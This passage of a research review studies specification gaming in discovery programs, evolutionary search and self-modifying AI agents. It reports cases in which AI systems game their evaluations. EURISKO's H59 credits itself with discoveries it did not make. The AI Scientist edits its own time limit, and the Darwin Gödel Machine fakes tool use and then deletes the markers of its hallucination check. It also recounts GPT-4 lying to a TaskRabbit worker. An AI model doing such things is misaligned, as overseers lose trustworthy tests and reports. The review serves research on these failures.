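In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat offers an explanation for both AM's success and its decline. AM defined each concept by a short program in the language LISP that tests whether something is an example of it. The test for a set of sets checks that an object is a set and that each of its elements is a set. Replacing "set" with "list" in both places gives a test for a list of lists, which is another sensible concept. Lenat concluded that AM had really been searching through short LISP programs. The search went well because LISP suits mathematics, so a small change to a short definition often produces another useful one. Once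 AM's definitions had grown to half a page, small changes seldom produced anything worthwhile.

*Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) shows that AM's most impressive change of vocabulary, the step from sets to numbers, was a narrow one. AM had one test for whether two lists were equal and another for whether they were the same size. A heuristic called CANONIZE searched for an operation that would turn any two lists of the same size into equal lists. The operation it produced replaced every element with the symbol T, so any list of three things became T, T, T. Lenat named these lists of Ts "Numbers", and AM then defined addition and multiplication on them.

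CANONIZE never worked again, because it could recognise only a handful of built-in ways of altering a list, and the strings of Ts had no further structure for it to use. Haase argues that a discovery program will stall unless it can build further concepts from its new ones. A program may therefore make one important change to its problem space without having a general ability to change it.

Other researchers complained that nobody could tell why AM had worked. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) call its techniques "somewhat obscure", and the computer scientist Tom Dietterich calls the program a methodological failure because no follow-up studies established why it succeeded and failed. Lenat's explanation is plausible, but it rests on his own reading of AM's behaviour.

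### EURISKO's heuristics about heuristics

Lenat's next program, EURISKO, represented its heuristics the same way as its other concepts, so heuristics could modify heuristics. It could also create new slots, the labelled fields that describe a concept, and it had access to its own control loop and much of its LISP code. Lenat supplied the starting concepts and the simulators it used to test its ideas.

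In one run, EURISKO generalised a heuristic called H12 because it had often been useful, and another heuristic recommended generalising anything with such a record. H12 had a quick preliminary check for whether it might apply, made up of several conditions joined by "and". EURISKO replaced "and" with "or". The new version passed the check much more often but was relevant no more often. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One that survived was a rule against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions.

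For years most such changes had produced rubbish. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown admit that learning new heuristics was much harder than they had expected, and they attribute the difficulty to how the heuristics were represented. Each AM heuristic had consisted of two large blocks of LISP, one for the conditions and one for the actions, and some blocks were more than a page long. Lenat gradually split them among dozens of specialised slots, which reduced the average piece of code from 60 lines to three. Small changes then often made sense again. EURISKO eventually began adding new kinds of slot itself, about one for every seven heuristics it found.

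EURISKO was allowed to rewrite more of its own code than it could usefully change, so classifying it by what it was allowed to rewrite would overstate how far it could transform its search. Lenat had made the control loop editable so that the program could improve it, but every attempt introduced bugs. EURISKO also tried to speed up its code by replacing a general equality test with a faster, stricter one. This occasionally improved the code, but most of the replacements were errors.

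### The Traveller fleets

EURISKO's best-known results come from a wargame called Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron. Each player designs a fleet of up to about 100 ships on a budget of a trillion credits, following more than a hundred pages of rules. A ship has some 50 parameters with about ten values each, which allows roughly 10⁵⁰ designs. Lenat added 146 concepts for the game, gave EURISKO a conventional fleet of twenty large ships to start from, and had it simulate battles between altered fleets. After each battle, the program compared the winner with the loser and turned some of the differences into new design rules, which guided later alterations.

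Most of the players at the 1981 national tournament entered fleets of about twenty ships, each with one enormous gun. The game's designers had arrived at a similar design using a mathematical model. EURISKO's fleet, which won the tournament, had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, the opponent's twenty ships sank about 15 of EURISKO's and lost five in the first exchange of fire. After four exchanges, the opponent had one ship left and EURISKO had 46.

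Some of the fleet's features exploited quirks in the rules. Damage to a ship's crew cut the number of people aboard to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit still left enough crew, at 100. The fleet also included a tiny, agile, unarmed ship that almost nothing could hit. If the battle was going badly, Lenat could leave that ship alone at the front, withdraw the others for repairs, and effectively start again.

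Whether this was a specification failure depends on whose purpose is used to judge it. The organisers evidently wanted something closer to a plausible naval battle, since they later changed the rules to remove the features EURISKO had exploited. Lenat wanted to win the tournament, and by that standard the fleet was a success. He freely described its innovations as loopholes and thought few of them applied to real ships.

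Every design EURISKO tried was legal under the rules from the start, and its new heuristics only changed which designs it tried. It found the unhittable ship by accident, when the last survivor of an otherwise terrible fleet was a small lifeboat that the enemy could not hit, round after round. A random search might have found the same ship, but EURISKO went on to make a rule that every fleet should include one, and then looked for a ship that could destroy it.

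The 1982 tournament provides better evidence that learned heuristics help a search find loopholes. The organisers banned repairs and made other changes, and according to Johnson they published the final rules only about a week before the event. Lenat told him that a week would not have been long enough in the first year. But EURISKO had kept a general heuristic that the best choice in Traveller is usually nearly extreme, and this quickly led it to a nearly defenceless ship that filled a key role in the new fleet. Most of the 1982 ships were fast and unarmoured, the reverse of the year before, and EURISKO won again. This is a small real example of Arbital's nearest unblocked strategy, in which closing one loophole leads the search to another.

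The heuristics' effect is still hard to separate from Lenat's own. He looked through EURISKO's results about every 12 hours of computing, deleted heuristics he considered invalid and rewarded ones he liked. He gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the win and the program 40 percent. He also compared guided and random changes in another domain, a simulation of evolving animals, and reported that random mutation made almost no progress, while mutation guided by heuristics progressed rapidly. He gives no figures for the comparison in that paper. The comparison also concerned speed of improvement, so it doesn't show whether guided searches find a larger share of loopholes.

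### The heuristic that credited itself

One of EURISKO's failures involved its ability to rewrite its own rules. The program gave each heuristic a worth of up to about 1,000, which depended partly on the discoveries the heuristic had helped to make. H59, one of the first heuristics EURISKO created, quickly reached 999. Lenat could not see at first why its worth was so high. When he monitored it, he found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a conjecture of high worth. In Johnson's slightly different account, the heuristic searched the pool of new concepts for the most valuable ones and put its name in the field that recorded their creator. In both accounts, H59 contributed nothing to the discoveries.

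Lenat found this kind of failure hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code and could have altered any safeguard he wrote. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program could not modify.

EURISKO could produce H59 because it could create rules that acted on its own records, and because the records it used to score those rules could be changed. A program with a fixed set of heuristics that didn't tamper with the records could not have produced H59. But a fixed search through all the rules EURISKO could write, with the same access to the records, could have found it too. By that comparison, access to the records caused H59, and self-modification added nothing.

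Self-modification also mattered because a program that chooses among its own rules needs a standard for judging them, which a program with fixed rules does not need. That standard is an additional specification and can have loopholes. Demke and Ventura's pseudo-transformational program adds no new standard, because its outer search reuses the scores of the inner one. In EURISKO, the record of which rule had made each discovery was separate from the worth of the discoveries, and H59 exploited that record without making any fleet or theorem look better than it was. This kind of failure is specific to programs that choose among their own rules, but one bug is weak evidence of how often it occurs.

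EURISKO also created a heuristic that judged all machine-made heuristics to be terrible and called for their elimination. One of the first heuristics EURISKO eliminated under this rule was the rule itself, which ended the problem. The rule was bad but not an instance of specification gaming, because nothing in Lenat's account suggests that it scored well.

Some of this may now be testable. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO (+Traveller?) found in public archives*, White_Flame describes finding the code for both programs in 2023 in an archive of Stanford's old computer files. White_Flame also reports that another user has since run EURISKO almost unchanged. An experimenter could freeze the heuristics in one copy, let them change in another, and give both the same number of simulated battles. Lenat's regular weeding would be harder to reproduce, so the experimenter would have to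 omit it from both runs or replace it with a fixed procedure.

### Libraries that grow

Library learning is a newer way for a program to extend its own language. *DreamCoder* (2020) describes a system that alternates between waking and sleeping phases. While awake, it searches for programs that solve a set of tasks. In one sleeping phase, it looks for patterns in the programs it has found and adds them to its library as new functions. In the other, it generates programs from the enlarged library and trains a neural network on them to predict which parts a new task is likely to need. DreamCoder can change its library and its network, but not the tasks, the examples that define success or the original building blocks.

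The new functions make some programs shorter and therefore easier to find. They do not let DreamCoder compute anything new, because it builds each one from parts it already has. Suppose a language has ten building blocks, and a search picks each part of a program at random. The chance of picking a particular six-part program is one in a million. If that program contains the same three-part fragment twice, and the library gains a function for that fragment, the program shrinks to two parts chosen from eleven blocks, and its chance rises to one in 121. The chance of any six-part program that cannot use the new function falls to one in 1,771,561.

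In Wiggins's terms this resembles a change in the search method more than a change in what the space contains. It also differs from the experiments with larger grammars, which made new programs expressible. A growing library could make wrong programs more or less common. If its functions come from correct solutions, they should steer the search towards more correct solutions. But the search accepts any program that fits the examples. If a faulty shortcut fits the examples for several tasks, the system would likely turn that repeated pattern into a library function, making it easier for later searches to find.

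The usual measures of success cannot show which of these happens. *LILO* (2023), a later library-learning system, searches for a program that gives the right output for every example in the task. *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics* (2021) scores a program 1 if it reproduces the examples and 0 otherwise. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) judges a library by how much it compresses a collection of programs, and a faulty fragment that recurs compresses as well as a sound one. No one seems to have published a count of the wrong programs that pass the examples as a library grows. To get one, an experimenter could hold back some examples for each task and record, after each round, how many accepted programs fail them. A second run with the original library and the same amount of computation would show whether the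 growth made a difference.

#### Libraries that go unused

Some systems build a library and then hardly use it. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, examined two systems based on language models. One of them, LEGO-Prover, writes formal proofs and stores lemmas, small proved results that might help with later problems. It had learned more than 20,000 lemmas, and 1,233 of them appeared in the prompts for its successful final attempts. Only one lemma appeared word for word in two solutions. Even when Berlot-Attwell and colleagues searched only for the lemmas' names, they found six reused, each only once.

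TroVE, the other system, writes Python functions to solve mathematics questions. Over 3,201 questions, it learned 15 functions and reused two of them in correct solutions, three times in total. One tests whether a number is a perfect square, and the other tests whether it is prime. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues prevented TroVE from using its library but still allowed it 15 attempts per question, accuracy rose on three of the four subjects they tested, and two of those increases were statistically significant.

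A later paper, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025), compared LEGO-Prover with Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler system that turns an informal proof into a formal one without building a library. LEGO-Prover used about six times as much computation per attempt with OpenAI's GPT-4o models, and 14 times as much with o3-mini. The table gives the percentage of problems each system solved.

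| Model and share of the test set | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, all | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o, 20% | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| GPT-4o, 10% | 25.0 | 29.2 | 22.2 |
| o3-mini, 10% | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |

With equal numbers of attempts, LEGO-Prover looked better in three of the four comparisons. With equal computation, the advantage disappeared or reversed, except for a 0.7-point difference that is within the normal variation between runs. LEGO-Prover sometimes copied or adapted a lemma from its prompt, but the lemmas were so specific that they helped with only one problem.

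These results leave open whether library learning can work in other settings. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that TroVE's questions were too varied to reward reusable functions, since standard Python libraries already cover what the questions have in common. But the results complicate any test of the present hypothesis, because a system designed to extend its own language may solve its problems without the extensions, and the machinery for extending it may use a lot of computation. If such a system gamed its specification more often than a simpler one, optimisation pressure could explain the difference, just as extra computation explained LEGO-Prover's apparent advantage.

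### Language models that evolve code

Recent systems use language models to rewrite code written in a general-purpose programming language. Their developers have reported several cases where the new code satisfied an evaluator without doing the intended task. The systems differ in how much of themselves they can change.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve keeps a population of candidate programs. Language models propose changes to them, and an evaluator written by the user scores the results. The evaluator and the models stay fixed during the search. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner applied AlphaEvolve to a large collection of mathematical problems and found that it would exploit a loosely written verifier. For example, a verifier meant to check that a function is never negative might sample it at only a thousand points. A function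 that is negative only between those points would pass. Any strong search over programs could find such a function without rewriting itself, so these cases are evidence about loose specifications and optimisation pressure.

Much the same is true of the AI CUDA Engineer, which Sakana AI announced in 2025. It evolves code for graphics processors and rewards code that runs fast and gives correct results. Sakana AI first reported very large speedups, then acknowledged that some of the code had exploited a flaw in the evaluation to avoid the correctness check. GenProg's patches for php had exploited their test setup in a similar way, although GenProg used a much more limited language and could not change its own search method.

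Sakana AI's earlier AI Scientist (2024) came closer to changing the conditions it ran under. It uses language models to propose research ideas, edit the code for experiments, run them and write papers. When some experiments ran over the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The limit was part of the specification, but a program that could edit files could change it. This took only one ordinary edit, without inventing a new concept or trying thousands of candidates. A coding assistant with the same permissions could have made the same edit.

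The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) is the nearest modern counterpart to EURISKO. It is a coding agent that rewrites its own code, including its tools and the way it organises its work, and keeps earlier versions to build new ones from. The underlying language model and the coding benchmarks do not change. Its developers noticed that the agent sometimes claimed to have used a tool, such as a test runner, when it had not. They had the system try to reduce these hallucinations and measured its progress with a check that relied on special markers in the agent's output. One version of the agent scored well by removing the markers, so the check could no longer detect hallucinations.

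As with H59, the change corrupted the evidence that the score depended on. An agent that could not edit its own code could not have removed the markers, but a separate program searching over versions of that code could have made the same deletion and received the same score. Self-modification mattered because it put part of the measurement system inside the code that the search could edit. It is not clear that it made any further difference.

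These reports can prove that a failure is possible, and good records can show how it happened, but they cannot show how often it happens without a count of the uneventful runs. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects surprising cases, mainly from research that had other aims. This makes it less likely that someone staged the behaviour, but the cases were still chosen because they were surprising.

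Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, argue that tests of a system's alignment go out of date if the system keeps evolving. Their argument mainly concerns systems that search for novelty without an explicit objective, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine had a score to raise. The missing markers still fit the argument, because the check was valid for the original agent but not after the agent's code changed.

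Lenat's remedy of protected code would address some of these failures. Developers could record tool use with software that the agent cannot edit, and enforce time limits from outside the experiment. Protected code would not have helped with AlphaEvolve's loose verifiers, because the candidate programs exploited them without changing them. The users had to write stricter verifiers, which a search that never altered its own rules would also have needed.

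## Collected cases, sorted by whose problem space they left

Most recorded cases of specification gaming come from systems much simpler than EURISKO or the Darwin Gödel Machine. Three collections describe many of these cases in enough detail to check whether the system changed its own problem space or only found something its designers had overlooked.

### How the collections were made

In digital evolution, a program searches for designs by copying candidates, mutating them and favouring the ones that do best, often as scored by a rule called a fitness function. Researchers had long swapped stories about the odd results, but few had published them. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked for such stories on the field's mailing lists and chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. They sorted them into four groups: fitness functions that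 rewarded the wrong thing, bugs that the search exploited, valid solutions that went beyond expectations, and results that resembled biology. Specification failures mostly belong to the first two groups.

Victoria Krakovna's running list has a narrower scope. In the post that launched it, *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018), she says she merged several scattered lists and was looking for behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". The list had about 60 examples by April 2020, according to Krakovna and colleagues.

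In August 2026, Dharna and colleagues extended the method to the rest of machine learning. Sixteen of their 26 anecdotes are newly documented, and the other ten come from the public record. The three collections are not independent samples, because Lehman and Clune worked on both this one and the 2018 one, Krakovna also took part, and some cases, such as CoastRunners, appear more than once.

Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into two kinds. In one, an agent keeps to the intended mechanics of its environment but exploits a flawed score. In the other, the score is reasonable, but the environment permits something the designers assumed was impossible. They call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because the score and the environment define the task together.

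One of Dharna and colleagues' examples is an early version of a hide-and-seek game whose playing area had no edge. The hiders won by picking up a wall and running away behind it forever. The researchers then enclosed the area and penalised agents for leaving it. Dharna and colleagues classify this case as an exploit of the environment because the repair changed both the environment and the score, but they say they could easily have classified it as an exploit of the score. Their division helps engineers decide what to repair, but it does not show whether the agents changed their problem space, since either kind of exploit can occur without such a change.

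### Two checks on each case

We can sort the cases by whether the solution lay outside the designer's space and whether the system changed its own space. To apply the second criterion, we need to agree on a definition of the system's space, because the same training run can count as exploration under one definition and transformation under another.

Here, the system's space is everything it could express with the sensors, actions and encoding it had when the search began. The system changes this space if it adds an action, a building block or a new encoding, or alters its own search method. Learning a new behaviour with the original sensors, actions and encoding does not count, and neither does a change the researchers made. If any new internal representation counted, almost every trained neural network would have changed its space, and the check would no longer distinguish the cases.

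### Five cases in detail

#### Surfing on boxes

After the researchers enclosed the hide-and-seek area, the two teams of agents developed the kind of strategies they had hoped for. The hiders wedged boxes into the entrances of their shelter, and the seekers used ramps to get over the walls. Later, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents apply a force to themselves whether or not they were standing on the ground. The hiders exploited a different bug that let them force a ramp through the wall and out of the seekers' reach by pushing it into a corner at the right angle.

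The researchers had not thought of a box as a vehicle, so box surfing was outside their problem space. It was in the agents' problem space from the start because the rule about forces applied to all their movements. Training combined that rule with a climb the agents could already perform.

#### Handing over the battle

In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, learning agents each control one unit of a small army in the strategy game StarCraft II and must coordinate to defeat an enemy army. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that rewards rose in the first experiments, which the team took as a sign of progress. When the team watched the battles, they found that the units were running out of the area in which the learning agents controlled them. The game's built-in AI, which was fairly competent, then took over the fighting.

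This looks more like a change of problem space than box surfing does, since the army gained a skilled commander that the agents had not been able to match. But the agents triggered the handover by running in a particular direction, which they could always do. The handover was already part of the software, and the agents did not write or alter the program that took over.

#### Playing a model of Doom

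David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber (2018) trained a controller for the shooting game Doom inside a learned imitation of the game. One neural network compressed each frame into a short code, and another learned to predict what would happen next. The controller, a small third network, practised in the world these predictions created. It scored well there, partly by moving in ways that stopped the monsters from shooting or put out fireballs as they began to form. Moving in these ways has no such effect in the real game.

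Ha and Schmidhuber blame errors in the imitation, which was unreliable in situations far from its training data. They also point out that the controller had access to the imitation's hidden state, much like a player who can see the game engine's memory.

The moves available to the controller never changed. If all three networks count as one system, that system did build the world it searched in. But it learned that world to predict the game, not to raise the controller's score, and a faulty hand-coded simulator could have had the same kind of loophole. The case is therefore best classed as a search of a fixed space. A system that kept revising its world model while pursuing a score would be harder to classify.

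#### A signal hidden in a map

CycleGAN is a method for translating images from one style to another, for example from aerial photographs to maps. It trains a network F that turns photographs into maps and a network G that turns maps into photographs, while two other networks judge whether the results look real. It also penalises the error after a round trip,

‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖,

where x is a photograph and y is a map. The hope was that F would express the photograph's content in the visible features of the map.

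Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained the method on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. The round trip restored details that the map did not appear to contain. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The map showed the area as solid grey, yet G reproduced the dots exactly, because F had encoded them in variations of the grey too slight for people to see. Adding random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 to the map changed the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did, and saving the map as a compressed JPEG destroyed the reconstruction.

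No legitimate solution was possible because many photographs, with different roof colours or trees in different places, correspond to the same map, so an ordinary map cannot contain enough information to restore any one of them. This fits the prediction from Wiggins's framework that failures cluster where the designer's space contains no high-scoring solution. Chu and colleagues propose adding an image channel to the map to hold the missing information. They had not yet tested this, but if it works, it would prevent the failure by enlarging the designer's space.

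There is a stronger case that CycleGAN changed its own language than that the game agents did, because F and G developed a shared code. G also became more sensitive to faint signals as training went on. But F always output a grid of pixel values, and the networks' structure stayed the same, so by the stricter convention the system's space did not change.

#### The evolved radio

*The Evolved Radio* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve a 25-kilohertz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave. Engineers normally use a capacitor to control the timing, but Layzell left capacitors out. A genetic algorithm set the switches on a board that could connect ten transistors in any arrangement, and it tested each arrangement as a physical circuit.

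Transistors connected at random hardly ever oscillate, so rewarding only oscillation gave the search nothing to build on. Layzell therefore rewarded any output, even noise. For frequencies above 60 hertz, the score was

fitness = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|),

where a is the average amplitude, f is the average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies measured, and k is a constant. At lower frequencies, only a counted. All the measurements came from 20 samples over two thousandths of a second, so a signal that was steady only for that long could score well. For example, a signal that averaged 20 kilohertz, with a lowest frequency 80 percent of its highest, would earn 0.8 × 20/25, or 64 percent, of the maximum reward for frequency.

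Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 percent of the target. Some other circuits also scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed a weak signal whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits used the board's printed tracks as an aerial to pick up radio waves from nearby computers, then amplified those waves.

Bird and Layzell argue that the circuit had constructed a new sensor that nobody had specified. They compare it with devices that Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958, in which an electric current grew iron threads between electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution. Pask rewarded useful behaviour by supplying more current, and in about half a day he trained one device to distinguish a 50-hertz tone from a 100-hertz tone. Such a device changed its own state space, so an observer modelling it would have to keep changing the number of variables.

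The comparison is convincing for what the radio could sense, but less so for the search that produced it. Pask's devices grew new parts, whereas Layzell's algorithm chose settings for the same switches throughout, and the settings that made a radio were available in the first generation. The radio waves were already in the laboratory too, but the engineers' idea of the circuit left out both. A search that runs on real hardware has access from the start to all the physics around it, including parts that the designers have ignored. Some of the genuine oscillators also depended on their surroundings and stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

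### Three accidental comparisons

Most anecdotes describe one system in one setting. Three that Dharna and colleagues collected also include a comparison between versions that differed in a limit, a search method or a training set. These resemble natural experiments, though none was designed to test this hypothesis.

#### A humanoid without a height limit

A common benchmark rewards a simulated humanoid for moving forward quickly, and ends the trial if its torso drops below a set height. Sumeet Batra and colleagues removed the height limit and used an algorithm that searches for varied gaits, which it classified by the share of time each foot spent on the ground. They had thought a share of zero was impossible. But without the limit, the humanoid immediately fell over and learned to propel itself with its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground.

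With the height limit in place, the fall would have ended the trial. The researchers made the new gait available by removing the limit, so the robot did not have to change its own problem space to find it. The case is evidence that enlarging a problem space can produce unforeseen solutions, whoever enlarges it. It does not show whether the larger space or the looser specification led to the gait, because removing the limit changed both.

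Lehman and colleagues describe a search for the fastest gait of a six-legged robot at every combination of foot contact, including none. When no feet could touch the ground, the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. It is debatable whether this was a failure, because the researchers wanted a range of gaits that a damaged robot could fall back on, and this one might have been useful.

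#### A hallucinated Oracle

In one benchmark task in NetHack, a dungeon game with complicated rules, an agent must find a character called the Oracle, who is somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels. Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent with Motif, a method that turns a language model's judgement of what looks like progress into a reward. The agent succeeded in 40 percent of attempts, far more than earlier methods did.

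The researchers found that the agent stayed on the first level and hunted for a monster called a yellow mold. Eating one makes the player's character hallucinate, so every monster on the screen keeps changing its appearance at random. Often, a monster next to the agent eventually looked like the Oracle, and the benchmark recorded a success.

Earlier methods had not found this exploit in the same game with the same faulty check. The researchers suspect that the language model's guidance made the search more powerful and exposed the agent to rarer parts of the game. If so, the case is evidence that a better search finds more loopholes in a fixed space. In Wiggins's terms, engineers had changed T, the way the agent searched, but the agent had not changed R.

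However, earlier methods often failed to reach the Oracle at all, so they produced few successes of any kind. A fair comparison would need the share of each method's successes that were false, which the anecdote does not include.

#### Crafting items that do not exist

OpenAI researchers trained a Minecraft model to imitate people in a large set of online gameplay videos, then made a second model by training the first with reinforcement learning on tasks such as obtaining a diamond. The reward function gave credit when an item appeared in the player's inventory. If a player clicks an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory without having been crafted. The player cannot use it, but the reward function counted it.

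The model trained on the full range of videos learned this trick and never reliably made a crafting table, which it needed for its first pickaxe. Another version, trained only on the first few minutes of play, avoided this problem. People nearly always make a crafting table and simple tools in those minutes, so the researchers think this model started with a stronger tendency to craft items properly.

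Both models used the same keyboard and mouse controls and had the same reward function, so neither had a larger action space or a looser specification. The difference supports the view that dispositions from training affect gaming. However, the early-game model was probably also better at the first steps of the task, so its success may reflect ability as much as disposition.

The glitch also differs from Arbital's unforeseen maximum because it was not the highest-scoring option. An agent that makes real tools can go on to collect more valuable items and earn much more total reward than the trick can provide. According to Dharna and colleagues, a model that could do this often enough would abandon the trick. A stronger search could therefore have reduced specification gaming in Minecraft, whereas it seems to have increased it in NetHack. Dharna and colleagues conclude that foundation models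 (large models trained on very broad data) can "supercharge" older kinds of failure. The Minecraft comparison suggests that whether they do depends on what the model has learned and whether the intended solution earns more reward than the exploit.

### Searches that did change themselves

A few systems in the collections altered their own search process. In one experiment that Lehman and colleagues mention, the mutation rate could evolve. The common view was that this would improve the results, but the populations evolved a mutation rate of zero. Most mutations are harmful, so a lineage that stops mutating does better for a while but can no longer adapt.

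The search had changed its own method and defeated the researchers' purpose, but the change left it with fewer reachable solutions, which is not what the hypothesis describes. The problem went away when selection was not limited to short-term improvements, so the failure required both that limit and control over the mutation rate.

A search for quantum optics experiments went much better. In 2014, Mario Krenn wrote a program that assembled virtual experiments from a toolbox of laboratory components, looking for complex forms of entanglement, a quantum link between particles. When an arrangement produced an interesting result, the program added it to the toolbox as a new component. Krenn gave the program two crystals, each able to produce a pair of photons entangled in three dimensions. He assumed that it could reach at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions, but it found a way to reach ten.

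Krenn first thought this was impossible. He and his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, then worked out that the program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s, in which the identity of the crystal that produced the photons adds a possibility. The program had extended its own toolbox and found a solution outside Krenn's problem space, and the result was a genuine discovery.

Like the functions in DreamCoder's library, the new components made some arrangements easier to find but did not make any new ones possible. Krenn says that they greatly sped up the search, but the anecdote does not show whether the program would have found the ten-dimensional state without them.

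### What the sorting suggests

The table classifies all ten cases, with the two self-altering searches at the end.

| Case | Outside the designer's space? | Did the system change its own space or search method? | Specification failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box surfing | Yes | No | Yes |
| StarCraft handover | Yes | No | Yes |
| Learned model of Doom | Yes | No, unless the model counts as part of the system | Yes |
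| CycleGAN's hidden signal | Yes | No, unless a learned code counts | Yes |
| Evolved radio | Yes | Not in its switch settings; disputed for its sensing | Yes |
| Humanoid on its hips | Yes | No; the researchers removed a limit | Debatable |
| Hallucinated Oracle | Yes | No | Yes |
| Minecraft crafting glitch | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evolving mutation rate | Yes | Yes, its search method | Yes |
| Quantum optics search | Yes | Yes, its toolbox | No |

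Specification failure does not require a system to change its own problem space. Box surfing and the StarCraft handover are both clear cases of failure without such a change, and either one is enough to show this. The conclusion holds even if the radio, CycleGAN and Doom cases all count as transformations.

Repeated failures do not require transformational search either. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Peter Krcah in which simulated creatures evolved to jump. Krcah first scored them by the highest point their centre of gravity reached, and some grew into tall towers that did not move. He then measured how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. Some creatures now grew a long pole with a heavy top, kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, so that the foot swung upwards. Their scores were nearly ten times as high. Arbital's argument about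 the nearest unblocked strategy relies on the system's options expanding, but here changing the score led to a new exploit with no apparent change in what the creatures could become.

The table gives little evidence about whether transformation makes failure more likely. Most systems cannot change their own space, so most failures would come from such systems even if transformation made failure more likely. If 2 percent of systems could change their space and failed five times as often as the others, they would still account for only about 9 percent of failures, and a random sample of eight failures would include none from these systems 46 percent of the time.

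Some anecdotes support another predictor, the range of solutions a system can express. In 1997, students in a class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One evolved player used an encoding that could represent very distant squares, and it won many games by immediately playing on one. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the square, ran out of memory and crashed. A player limited to nearby squares could not have done this. The encoding's range came from the program's design, not from anything the player changed.

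FunSearch is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model evolves programs for mathematical problems. Alex Novikov thinks that searching for executable code, as FunSearch does, is particularly prone to reward hacking, probably more so than searching a more restricted class of objects. One FunSearch program found where the correct answer was stored in memory and changed it to make it easier to match. Novikov gives no counts, but his impression agrees with the increase in spurious solutions that Padhi and colleagues measured when they enlarged their grammars.

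FunSearch also shows that people can improve a problem space by narrowing it. Researchers noticed a symmetry in some of the high-scoring programs for a problem about sets of points. They restricted the search to sets with that symmetry and quickly found much larger sets than before.

### Reporting bias and reconstructed expectations

Every entry in the table's second column is "yes", but the way people gathered the cases nearly guarantees this. Dharna and colleagues asked for stories in which AI surprised its creators, especially in ways that might seem unsafe. A loophole that the designers had expected but not closed would fit that request poorly. Surprising failures are therefore bound to dominate the collection, and their number is not evidence that failures usually come from outside the designer's problem space.

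Publicity affects the counts too. Krakovna's list received new submissions after it attracted attention, according to a comment on *Specification gaming examples in AI*. Many failures never reach any list because, as Lehman and colleagues explain, researchers usually fix the bug, rerun the experiment and publish only the final version. The lists probably overrepresent amusing failures and greatly undercount failures overall.

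Few of the anecdotes come with the number of runs behind them, so they don't show how common an exploit is. An exploit that appears in half of all runs and one that appears once in ten thousand can each supply one story. Bird and Layzell come closest to giving a rate. Ten of their 20 runs produced true oscillators, so at most ten can have ended with a radio, but they do not say how many did. Lehman and colleagues think that a gap between the intended and actual fitness function is probably the most common source of surprise in digital evolution. They base this on their judgement as experienced researchers and leave a survey of how often surprises occur to future work.

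The designer's problem space is also hard to establish afterwards. Lehman and colleagues warn that hindsight bias makes people overestimate how predictable an outcome was. Chu and colleagues note that CycleGAN's hidden signal is less surprising once one sees that a map cannot contain all the details of a photograph. It can also be unclear how broad the space was. When Layzell left out capacitors, he knew that an earlier evolved circuit had exploited obscure electrical properties of its components, so he was already open to unusual physics. The radio he and Bird reported was outside his space only if that space contained particular kinds of circuit rather than every circuit that exploits such properties. Designers could make this check more reliable by writing down the solutions they expect, and the ones they would accept, before they start the search.

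Retellings can also exaggerate what a system did by itself. In a 2023 safety evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment to persuade a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. Early news reports made it sound as if the model had come up with the idea of hiring a person, which would have meant that it expanded its own options. The model did come up with the lie, but Dharna and colleagues point out that the researchers had suggested hiring a worker, supplied the account and operated the browser.

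## Controlled experiments on learning agents and language models

Controlled experiments, unlike collections of anecdotes, let researchers count every run and change one factor while holding the rest constant. They have done this with the size of an agent's network, the precision of its actions, its training, its effort, the difficulty of its task and the wording of its instructions. The results help separate rival explanations of specification failure, but no experiment has yet compared a system that can change its own problem space with an otherwise equal one that can't.

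### Larger networks and finer actions

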